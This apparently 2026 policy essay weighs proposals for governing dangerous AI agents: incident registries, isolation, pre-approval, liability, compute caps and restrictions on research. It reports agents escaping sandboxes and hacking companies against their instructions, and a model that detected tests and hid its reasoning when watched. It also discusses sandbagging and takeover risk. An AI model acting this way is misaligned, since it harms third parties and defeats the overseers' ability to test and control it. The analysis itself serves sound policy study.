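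The letter has no legal force, and the body does not exist yet. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed it, compares the registry to the study of aviation accidents, which lets the whole industry learn from each crash. He adds that countries could share reports without adopting the same regulations (Arab48, *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة*, 2026).

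The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, already runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) records several of these cases, but it is an AI-generated summary of a news article. A registry with compulsory reports would be more useful because it could include incidents that never reach the press.

Isolation raises more practical problems. Most leading models can write software and find flaws in it, so "cyber-capable" could describe nearly all of them. A developer can test a model on a disconnected computer, but can't sell it that way to customers who want it to search the web or book a flight. If governments applied the default strictly to deployed models, many current agents would have to go offline until the new body had written its standards. The scientists say the default would apply "initially",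 but how long that lasts would depend on an organisation that doesn't exist yet.

Isolation may also make tests less informative. Dan Lahav runs Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks. He told The Next Web that testers need to get as close as possible to the real threat. Irregular has an interest in defending this view, since its own configuration mistakes let models reach the internet. Still, the argument has some merit, because a model that fails to attack a simplified copy of a network might succeed against a real one. More realistic copies would cost more, and a capable agent might still notice the difference.

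### Were the incidents just engineering failures?

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but didn't sign the letter. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and aren't evidence of existential risk. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes his view as being that the agents came from "leaky sandboxes", meaning test environments that should have been closed.

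The signatories partly agree, and their letter calls some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI in Sweden, holds companies responsible even more firmly. She wrote on LinkedIn that deceptive behaviour in a test is evidence about the developer's safety measures, and that talk of what a model "wants" distracts from this. The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’* lists her preferred remedies, including compulsory testing before deployment, incident reporting and liability for foreseeable harm.

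LeCun's explanation fits the Meta case very well, because the model did what its testers asked, but to the wrong company. The explanation fits the OpenAI case less well. A leak explains how the agents reached the internet, but not why they broke into a company nobody had told them to attack, while acknowledging that this violated their instructions. Better containment would have prevented both incidents, so people who disagree about the cause can still support it as an immediate remedy.

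If LeCun is right, good containment and competent staff may be enough, and a ban on long-term planning agents would be unnecessary. But if Cohen's group is right, containment will become less reliable as agents become more capable, because finding a way out is useful for many goals. The 2026 incidents can't settle the disagreement, since nobody has seen how a much more capable agent would behave in a well-built test environment.

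### The cost of a ban

A ban on all agents that write and run code would affect products that many programmers use every day. Suppose that 50 times a day, a programmer's assistant writes a small change, runs it and reads the error. If the programmer had to spend a minute starting each run, that would take 50 minutes a day. If the law instead let the assistant run code in a copy of the project with no internet access, the programmer might need to approve only the final version. This rule would preserve most of the benefit, although the assistant couldn't download the latest version of a library.

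The ban that Cohen's group proposes would be less of a burden today because it covers only sufficiently capable planners, but the burden would grow as companies came to rely on agents for longer projects. Question-answering systems like LawZero's could replace some of this work, though people would have to carry out the steps themselves. For now, strict limits on actions and connections seem better for ordinary agents than a ban based on autonomy levels, because they address the kind of failure that has already happened and officials can tighten them as agents improve. These limits would be much less reliable against an agent that could defeat its containment, which is the danger a ban on building such agents is meant to prevent.

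### What the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act has no separate rules for agents. The rules that apply to an agent depend on the model inside it and on what people use it for. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to ensure adequate cybersecurity and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act will also require human oversight, including a way to stop the system, for uses it classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants. Those duties have not yet taken effect.

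Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI, but the response to the summer's incidents gives some reason for doubt. When The Next Web looked into them in late August, no European authority had said publicly that anyone had notified it, and the enforcement unit had about 36 people. It is also uncertain whether the incidents count as "serious" under the Act, which mainly concerns models on the European market, whereas OpenAI's test involved an unreleased model.

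The United States has no federal law specifically governing these models, according to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*, and the Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments such as the White House accord. General laws still apply. Federal law forbids unauthorised access to computers, but the offence usually requires intent, which prosecutors would struggle to prove if no person ordered the break-in. Victims could sue the developer for negligence if they found out what happened, but two of the three companies that Claude broke into heard about it from Anthropic.

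## Approval before training or release

Existing law mostly deals with rogue AI agents after they have done damage. An approval rule would require developers to give a regulator evidence of safety before training or releasing a system, as drug companies must before selling a new drug. If the evidence was inconclusive, the developer could not proceed, just as a drug with inconclusive trials stays off the market.

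Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill from autumn 2026, companies would need final approval from a new federal department before public deployment, Roll Call reports. A draft bill that Anthropic was circulating at the time would put the burden of proof on the government rather than on companies. The podcast host Rob Wiblin explains in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that to halt a training run, the Commerce Secretary would have to personally approve a detailed case and convince a court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work. The judge would not have to defer to the regulator, and a stop order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved the whole case again.

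If officials believed that a model had a 10% chance of causing human extinction next year, they could withhold approval under the Act. Wiblin thinks it is unclear whether they could get a stop order under the draft, because the danger may not count as "present or impending".

### From a planned training run to withdrawal

Suppose a company needs approval to train Heron, a general-purpose model that will write and run code for its customers.

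The company first notifies the regulator of what it plans to train, with how much compute and for what purpose. Aguirre's rules depend on how many of his three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) are strong in the system. If only one is strong, the developer could start training without permission. If two are, it would have to register with its national authority, and if all three are, it would need approval of a safety and security plan. *A Narrow Path* would require a training licence for any run above a compute threshold. The Act would require a pre-development plan.

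The regulator needs this information early because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were running on an unreleased model, and a thief could steal Heron's weights the day after training ends.

The next step is the risk assessment, in which the company lists the ways Heron could do serious harm. *Declare and Justify* (2024) explains why it is hard to know that the list is complete. Evaluators have to think of every route to misuse that a well-funded criminal could find, and for loss of control they also have to cover routes that the model might discover but no evaluator has considered.

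The company then writes a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Heron's might be that the model can't help an amateur make a dangerous virus, because it failed the hardest steps in tests, and that filters would block such requests anyway. Aguirre would require a safety case to show that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. For a system with all three properties, he would also require an off switch that nobody can remove.

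Outsiders check the argument, but at present companies largely decide who those outsiders are. The United States has a federal testing centre, CAISI, but it began as a place where companies could voluntarily submit models. Andrew Strait, who recently left Britain's AI Security Institute, says there are no universal standards for testing AI safety, unlike in aviation or restaurants, according to América TeVé's *Anthropic y OpenAI alertan sobre la seguridad de IA*. Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, says the companies aren't asking for more oversight from the agency that could provide it. Instead, they are promising to write their own audit criteria.

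The regulator now decides whether to approve Heron. If it does, it has to keep monitoring the model, because the approval covers Heron only as it was when tested. If the company later connects Heron to customers' bank accounts, the earlier tests no longer cover what it can do. *A Narrow Path* addresses this with a separate licence for applications that greatly increase a licensed model's capabilities.

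The last step is withdrawal, which is easy to order while Heron runs only on the company's own computers. Once the company publishes the weights, thousands of people may have copies that no regulator can recall, so officials should demand much stronger evidence before approving publication. Withdrawal also depends on who has the power to order it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from one Democrat and one Republican, would create an emergency shutdown power. But the blogger thezvi warns in *AI #179 Part 2* that an under-secretary in the Commerce Department would control enforcement and the bill would permanently override state laws, so nobody else could act if that official chose not to.

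| | Before training | Before release | If the regulator is still unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, for systems with all three properties | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below an authorised level | No release |
| *A Narrow Path* | A training licence above a compute threshold | Another licence if an application greatly increases capabilities | No licence |
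| Sanders and Casar's Act | A pause until rules exist, then a plan submitted to the department | Final approval by the department | No release |
| Amodei's November plan | A risk assessment | Tests by the government or bodies it licenses | Release, unless the government blocks it |

Sanders and Casar unveiled the Act on 23 September, before it had a bill number, according to Roll Call. It would pause the development of advanced AI until its Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a scientific and technical board, had issued safety rules. Delays at the department would prolong the pause, giving companies a reason to help the department and opponents of AI a reason to obstruct it. The threat of prison should discourage executives from training AI before applying for approval.

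Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The bill's chances have probably improved since September, but Trump could still veto it.

### Liability for harm

Approval can fail, so Aguirre would also change who pays when a system causes harm. Under ordinary negligence rules, a victim has to show that the developer was careless. Suppose Heron breaks into a hospital's computers and causes $50 million of damage. The hospital would have to prove what the company should have done differently, even though the company holds most of the evidence. Under *strict liability*, the hospital would only have to prove that Heron caused the damage.

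For systems with all three of his properties, Aguirre would make this liability *joint and several*. The hospital could recover the full $50 million from any of the companies responsible, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence. Developers of weaker, narrower or more passive systems could return to the ordinary rule, which would give companies a financial reason to build tools.

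Prior approval is most valuable for disasters that liability can't cover. Strict liability works well for damage that a company can afford. But a firm worth $2 billion can't pay for a $2 trillion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Insurance would help when the damage is too large for the company but not for its insurer, because an insurer that expects to pay will inspect the company's precautions.

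InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants companies to remain liable under existing law even when they comply with the new safety rules. This is sensible because rules in this field can be out of date within a year. If compliance were a complete defence, a company that knew of a new danger would have less reason to do more than the rules required.

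### Amodei's two essays

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which he thought did little damage only because the agents weren't capable of more. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

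Amodei saw little point in the 2023 pause letter. Models at that time couldn't act coherently or deceive people to any great extent, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models about what can go wrong. He therefore thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend the time on alignment.

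The September plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as some banks do with government supervisors. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law or other rules might prevent this. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

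In November Amodei proposed turning these ideas into law, with five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would have to assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents publicly.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed private bodies would test for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that summarises the principles, notes that it would have to follow a defined administrative process.
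3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law would make the access that Anthropic already gives compulsory for its competitors.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Regulators could extend the wait, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026).
5. **Pacing.** The government could block training or use when a model's capabilities passed certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards.

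These would be minimum requirements, and states could pass stricter ones. The second principle lets the government refuse, but apparently doesn't make a company wait for approval. The fifth moves some of the burden to the company, which would have to improve its safeguards to continue. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further in a memo published the same day. They want companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

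Anthropic has begun to follow parts of Amodei's plan voluntarily. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and that Amodei said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. InfoCom adds that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others will follow.

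### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, is more open to a short pause. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) lists four options for the American government: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, a limit on which models may help with AI research, and a cap on risk. It treats the pause as a stopgap that the government could order now with little preparation. It puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would take roughly a year to catch up if American companies stopped,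 because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. If that is right, a pause of a few months would not necessarily give up the lead, but a pause of several years probably would unless China joined it.

The argument from benefits is also weaker against a pause than against a complete ban on AI. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that people could keep using today's models and finding new uses for them. They would lose only what more capable models could have added during the pause. That loss could still be large if better models would speed up medical research.

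Amodei's opponents dispute his third reason most. Common Dreams (2026) reports that Casar responded to the November essay by repeating that AI "too powerful for humans to control" should be illegal. If Amodei is wrong about safety, slowing progress for a year or two only postpones the disaster, unless the company notices in time and keeps its promise to stop.

### How much time a wait would buy

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, told TechCrunch that the proposed waiting periods were "too fast". According to Common Dreams, he thinks the industry could still get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement, and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Amodei could respond by citing his other principles and the regulators' power to extend the wait, but both depend on regulators being willing to use them.

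Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the rule's effect using the AI Futures Project's model of how fast AI might improve. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day version that Anthropic plans to try delayed it by 37 days. Both delays are shorter than the extra year or two Amodei wanted.

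The delay to research is short because researchers keep working with the previous model during the wait. Suppose each new model makes research 10% faster than the one before. If researchers have to use the old model for 60 more days, they lose about six days of work per generation. The loss would be greater if models began to improve in large jumps.

These figures come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, so the exact number of days means little. But the reason the delay is short doesn't depend on the details, and Yoon's criticism looks right if the purpose is to gain years. The wait also gives testers time with a finished model before it influences its successor, and sixty days is a reasonable period for that.

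The AI Futures Project suggests a much longer wait, in which companies could use a model for AI research only after perhaps nine months had passed since it finished training. The public would then probably have access to a model before it worked on its own successors, and a model capable of sabotaging research would get the chance to do so later. The project also expects the rule to have its largest effect if AI self-improvement is fast, so people who doubt that it will be fast have less reason to object.

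Either rule would need auditors who can tell AI research from other work. A programmer who asks Heron to speed up a database may also be speeding up the next training run. Regulators would also have to decide when the waiting period starts. If every update restarts it, companies will postpone security fixes, but if no update does, a company could keep improving an old model whose wait has already ended.

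### Anthropic's lobbying and the cost to small firms

Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, called Amodei's November essay very good but said he didn't expect Anthropic to act on it. He argued that the company had supported only one federal bill, the draft that Wiblin describes, which did almost the opposite of what the essay recommends. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that Anthropic's past lobbying fits a company that wants to race to recursive self-improvement with as little democratic oversight as possible.

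The two texts conflict. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stronger laws, while the draft would have stopped them from requiring companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or get independent evaluations. He also wants the government to be able to block dangerous training, which the draft would have made very hard.

Bullock says people at Anthropic describe the bill as a mistake, which he doesn't find plausible. In the essay, Amodei promises to make passing as much of the five principles as possible one of his top priorities. Bullock proposes a fair test, in which somebody writes the bill that the essay describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports it.

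David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, attacks the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company is using regulation to keep out smaller ones. If testing costs $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue, while a company with $5 million can't afford the testing. Sacks is especially worried about the effect on the many small custom models that businesses now make for themselves.

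A threshold would address much of this. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, suggests regulating companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or compute, rather than each model. The FRONTIER Act's full licensing scheme would likewise apply only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending, according to thezvi. But a spending threshold would exempt a dangerous model that is cheap enough to make. Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and alter.

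The conflict of interest is more troubling when companies choose their own evaluators. An evaluator that depends on Anthropic for access and future work has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to. A regulator could assign the evaluators and pay them from a fee on the whole industry.

### Can anyone judge a model's future danger?

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, doubt that regulators can judge models one at a time. They argue that neither scientists nor officials know how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. According to Common Dreams, they warn that companies could continue to act dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

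Their criticism also applies to their own organisation's fourth option, which depends on this kind of judgement. Outside assessors would estimate how much existential risk each company's operations create, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. Each company's average would have to stay below a limit, such as 1% a month.

The AI Futures Project admits that its limit, a 1% risk of permanently disempowering humanity, is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour. The project chose 1% because it thinks a full-speed transition to AI that outclasses top experts might carry a 75% risk of an AI takeover, and that good regulation in the United States alone might reduce this to 40%.

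A monthly limit also doesn't cap the total risk. If three companies each ran a 1% risk of catastrophe every month, the chance of at least one would be about 42% after 18 months and 66% after three years. A regulator would need to lower the monthly limit if the transition took longer than expected.

This option is attractive because it would reward companies for making AI safer, not only for making it more slowly. A company could keep advancing if it switched to a safer design, even an expensive one. But the project acknowledges that companies would put pressure on the assessors, and that a hostile government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked. Auditors can check a rule about compute or the age of a model much more easily than a subjective estimate. The assessors also have little to build on, since METR's existing report on the companies gives no numerical estimate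 of risk.

### Evidence for a yes or a no

Test results give a regulator much stronger grounds for refusing approval than for granting it. If Heron helps a tester design a dangerous virus, the regulator has good reason to refuse until a safeguard prevents this. If Heron fails to help, it may still do better in real use than in any test, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out.

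The newest models have made even this evidence harder to interpret. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it.

If a model can sometimes tell that it is being tested, the value of a clean test depends on what a dangerous model does when it is unsure. Suppose testers initially think there is a 10% chance that Heron has a harmful aim. If a harmful Heron had a 50% chance of recognising each test and misbehaved whenever it didn't, ten clean tests would lower that probability to about 0.01%. If it behaved well whenever it suspected a test, ten clean tests might leave the probability at 10%. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth for a model like Astra.

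Approval therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour. Testers can train a copy of Heron on the dangerous task, which makes it harder for the model to hide an ability by doing badly on purpose. If this copy still can't do the task, the company has a fairly good argument that the ordinary version can't help an amateur do it. Limits enforced by software outside the model, or proofs about that software, could support approval for narrower uses.

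Regulators can also examine the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most companies say only that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Several judge their own risk relative to their competitors', so standards could fall across the industry. A regulator could require licensed companies to name a person with the power to stop training, and could refuse a licence if the model weights were badly protected. Anthropic has treated inadequate security as a reason to postpone its own training run, so other companies would find it hard to argue that refusing a licence on those grounds is unreasonable.

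None of this would be enough to approve the most capable agents for general use. They already have some of the dangerous abilities, so their safety cases have to rely on safeguards that users keep defeating and on the agents' aims, which testers can't observe. A regulator that applied the drug standard honestly would have refused Astra based on the testers' statement alone, and would probably have to refuse its successors until testing improved. Requiring developers to prove such agents safe before approval would therefore be close to the pause that Amodei rejects. A regulator could avoid this by accepting weaker evidence, but its approval would then be the kind of stamp that Westover and Sheffield describe.

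## Limits on training runs and on AI research

A regulator that can't tell whether a model is dangerous can still find out how much compute a company plans to use to train it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, would prefer to limit models' abilities directly. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that this would mean waiting until a model exists, when it may be impossible to contain.

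Compute is easier to predict, because a company can estimate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb for language models estimates the FLOP needed by multiplying the number of weights by the number of text fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion fragments would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors can later check the figure against the number of chips used and how long they ran.

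However, compute is only loosely related to danger. A model trained on good data can outperform one trained with more FLOP on bad data, and MIRI admits that nobody knows how many FLOP a superintelligence would take. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from the AI company Cohere, adds that risk depends on more than a model's ability. For example, a mediocre model that controls a power station could do more damage than a brilliant one that only answers exam questions.

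President Biden's October 2023 executive order set the first compute threshold in force, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024). The order required companies to register models above 10²⁶ FLOP but didn't stop them from training them, and Trump later revoked it.

### Three proposed caps

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning the development, possession and use of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of systems above 10²¹ FLOP would have to show that they follow safety rules, and governments would review the cap at least once a year. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, so companies would have to withdraw most of their best products.

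Aguirre would set the cap a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, which no company had reached when he published his essay. He would also limit the speed at which a system may run to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the output of 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that many of these proposals use as a unit. Companies would have to report any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP or run at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

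Aguirre's cap is stricter than it looks because it also counts the compute used to prepare the data and to train any larger model that helped teach the new one. If a company uses 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model and then 2 × 10²⁶ to train a smaller one on its answers, the smaller model counts as 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP and exceeds the cap.

In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues use the same cap as Miotti but apply it only to new training runs, so people could keep using existing models. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only methods from an approved list. *Post-training*, which includes any further training of an existing model, could not exceed 10²³ FLOP. The treaty's technical body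 could allow larger runs for safe purposes such as self-driving cars.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti's threshold for regulation | 1.4 days |
| 10²² | Start of monitoring in Scher and colleagues' draft | 2 weeks |
| 10²³ | Their limit on post-training | 5 months |
| 10²⁴ | The ban in both treaties; about $1 million of computing in 2025 | 4 years |
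| 3–5 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, all close to the best models of 2025 | 12–20 years |
| 10²⁶ | A level the largest runs had probably passed by early 2026 | 400 years |
| 10²⁷ | Aguirre's cap | 4,000 years |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is the source of the figure for the largest runs, and it also found that the compute used in them has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a company that had just passed 10²⁶ FLOP would reach Aguirre's cap in about 17 months. His cap would therefore stop the next generation or two of models. Both treaties are stricter and would stop anyone from training another model on the scale of today's leading models.

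### Sixteen chips

Scher and colleagues would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the same total computing power in other chips, outside monitored sites. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory, and perhaps half of that is useful in practice, so 16 of them do about 8 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. At that rate, they would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴.

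Scher and colleagues give about half these times because they assume the chips use less precise numbers, which doubles their speed. Even at that speed, an illegal run would take two years, and MIRI thinks a run of such unprecedented length might attract attention. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few hobbyists. But MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find clusters this small.

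A group could train a model faster by linking several hidden clusters. Ten sets of 16 chips would cost about $5 million and could, in theory, finish a 10²⁴ run in five months. The draft forbids this, and it is currently hard to do because training needs very fast connections between chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who co-wrote the draft treaty, warns that better methods of *distributed training*, which spreads one run across many sites, could remove this obstacle. He suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but admits that skilled groups might be able to hide this traffic.

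### How progress weakens a cap

A fixed cap gets weaker as training methods and data improve. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, training would be 3³ = 27 times as efficient, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of a factor of six each year. At that rate, training would be 216 times as efficient after three years, and the same run would match one of 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, which is on the scale of the leading models.

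Negotiators could lower the thresholds each year to compensate. If they cut them threefold a year, after three years the threshold for the ban would fall to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP and the limit of 16 chips to about 0.6 of a chip. Inspectors would then have to worry about ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor these, and think it would be wrong to try.

Estimates of the yearly improvement vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of about three to four times. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives Ho's current guess of about ten times, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*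 (2025) has the highest figures, 16 to 60 times depending on how one combines the data. Its forecast for the following year is about 20 times, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

| Yearly improvement | What a 10²⁴ run in three years would match today | Years until a 10²² run matches a 10²⁴ run today |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 |
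| 10 times | 10²⁷ | 2.0 |
| 20 times | 8 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 |

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. The 2024 estimate covers only the first stage of training, while MIRI's includes post-training. MIRI also looks at *catch-up* progress, meaning how much less compute later developers need to reach a level that someone else has already reached. This measure is more relevant to a treaty that has to stop small groups from copying the leaders. But all these estimates rely on scarce data about how much compute companies used, and on benchmark scores, which overstate progress if developers train their models to do well on those tests.

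If the rapid gains in efficiency depend on scale, a cap on the size of training runs would also slow those gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the improvement between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scales. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. In the paper's experiments, it cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying the results to the runs a cap would limit requires a very long extrapolation. Ho also thinks much of the progress comes from better data, which may not depend on scale to the same extent.

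How strict the draft treaty would be also depends on how fast efficiency improves. MIRI acknowledges that today's leading models aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense, so a ban on anything a hundredth of their size may look excessive. But MIRI assumes the treaty would take one or two years to come into force. If efficiency rose tenfold a year for two years, a 10²⁴ run would match a 10²⁶ run today, and the cap would still allow new models about as good as those of early 2026. If efficiency rose threefold a year, the cap would allow only models somewhat better than gpt-oss-120B.

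### What researchers could no longer study

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, since steady progress would keep weakening a compute cap alone. They argue that progress could also jump with little warning, and cite an estimate that the transformer alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress. Another of their reasons is that someone might find an approach to AI that needs hardly any compute, which would make the thresholds useless.

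The draft treaty would restrict research into:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train
- distributed training that would let people develop superintelligence outside monitored sites, and methods designed to evade the thresholds
- better AI chips and better ways to make them.

An international office would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Countries would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned work. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate models, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance AI's general abilities.

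Scher and colleagues think this is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The head of one Amazon laboratory said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge compute budget to build a leading model. Inspectors could interview these people and track where they work. Governments could also help them find other jobs, as the International Science and Technology Center did for Soviet nuclear scientists from 1994.

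These numbers make it difficult to assemble a large secret team, because other countries would notice if several hundred well-known researchers disappeared from public life. Small secret projects are harder to rule out. Tens of millions of people may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might be able to develop a different kind of AI.

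### Scientific freedom

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and rely mainly on precedents from national security. A 1946 American law makes information about how to make nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, works it out. It is unclear whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. An American ban on publishing AI research would probably face the same question.

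The nuclear precedent is also weaker than it looks, because the government employed most of the people who understood the subject when it imposed secrecy, whereas universities all over the world already teach machine learning. Cryptography is a closer comparison because it has many civilian uses. The United States treated it as a military technology and restricted private work on it until 1996. Cryptography now protects online banking and private messages, so keeping those restrictions would have been very harmful.

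The 1975 Asilomar conference is a more encouraging example. Biologists there agreed to voluntary guidelines that prohibited some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. But an AI company would be giving up much more than they did. The biologists gave up a short list of experiments, not the main goal of their field, and few of them stood to lose a fortune by complying.

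Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start by restricting funding and publication. Ending public grants for banned topics would probably raise fewer legal problems than censoring papers, but it would have little effect on companies that pay for their own research.

### Separating dangerous research from ordinary research

Suppose a hospital team finds a way to train a tumour-detection model with a tenth of the usual compute. The method is harmless if it depends on some peculiarity of medical scans. If it works on any kind of data, someone could use it to train a language model with 10²⁴ FLOP that would previously have needed 10²⁵. The team may not know whether it does until somebody tries it on a language model, and that experiment might be illegal under limits on AI research. Methods developed for one task can turn out to work on many others, as the transformer did after Google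 researchers developed it while working on translation.

As a partial solution, the draft treaty would let researchers ask the international office whether a project was allowed, and would require each country to set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries. This would help cautious people who recognised what they had found. It would also slow a lot of harmless work, especially at first, because officials would have a strong incentive to refuse in doubtful cases.

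Safety research can also make models more useful. Rewarding a model for answers that people prefer, for example, does this while making it follow instructions more reliably. A strict ban could therefore obstruct the alignment research that would have to succeed before governments lifted the restrictions. Allowing this work under supervision would be better, although the supervisors would need to understand it nearly as well as the researchers do.

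### Improving models that already exist

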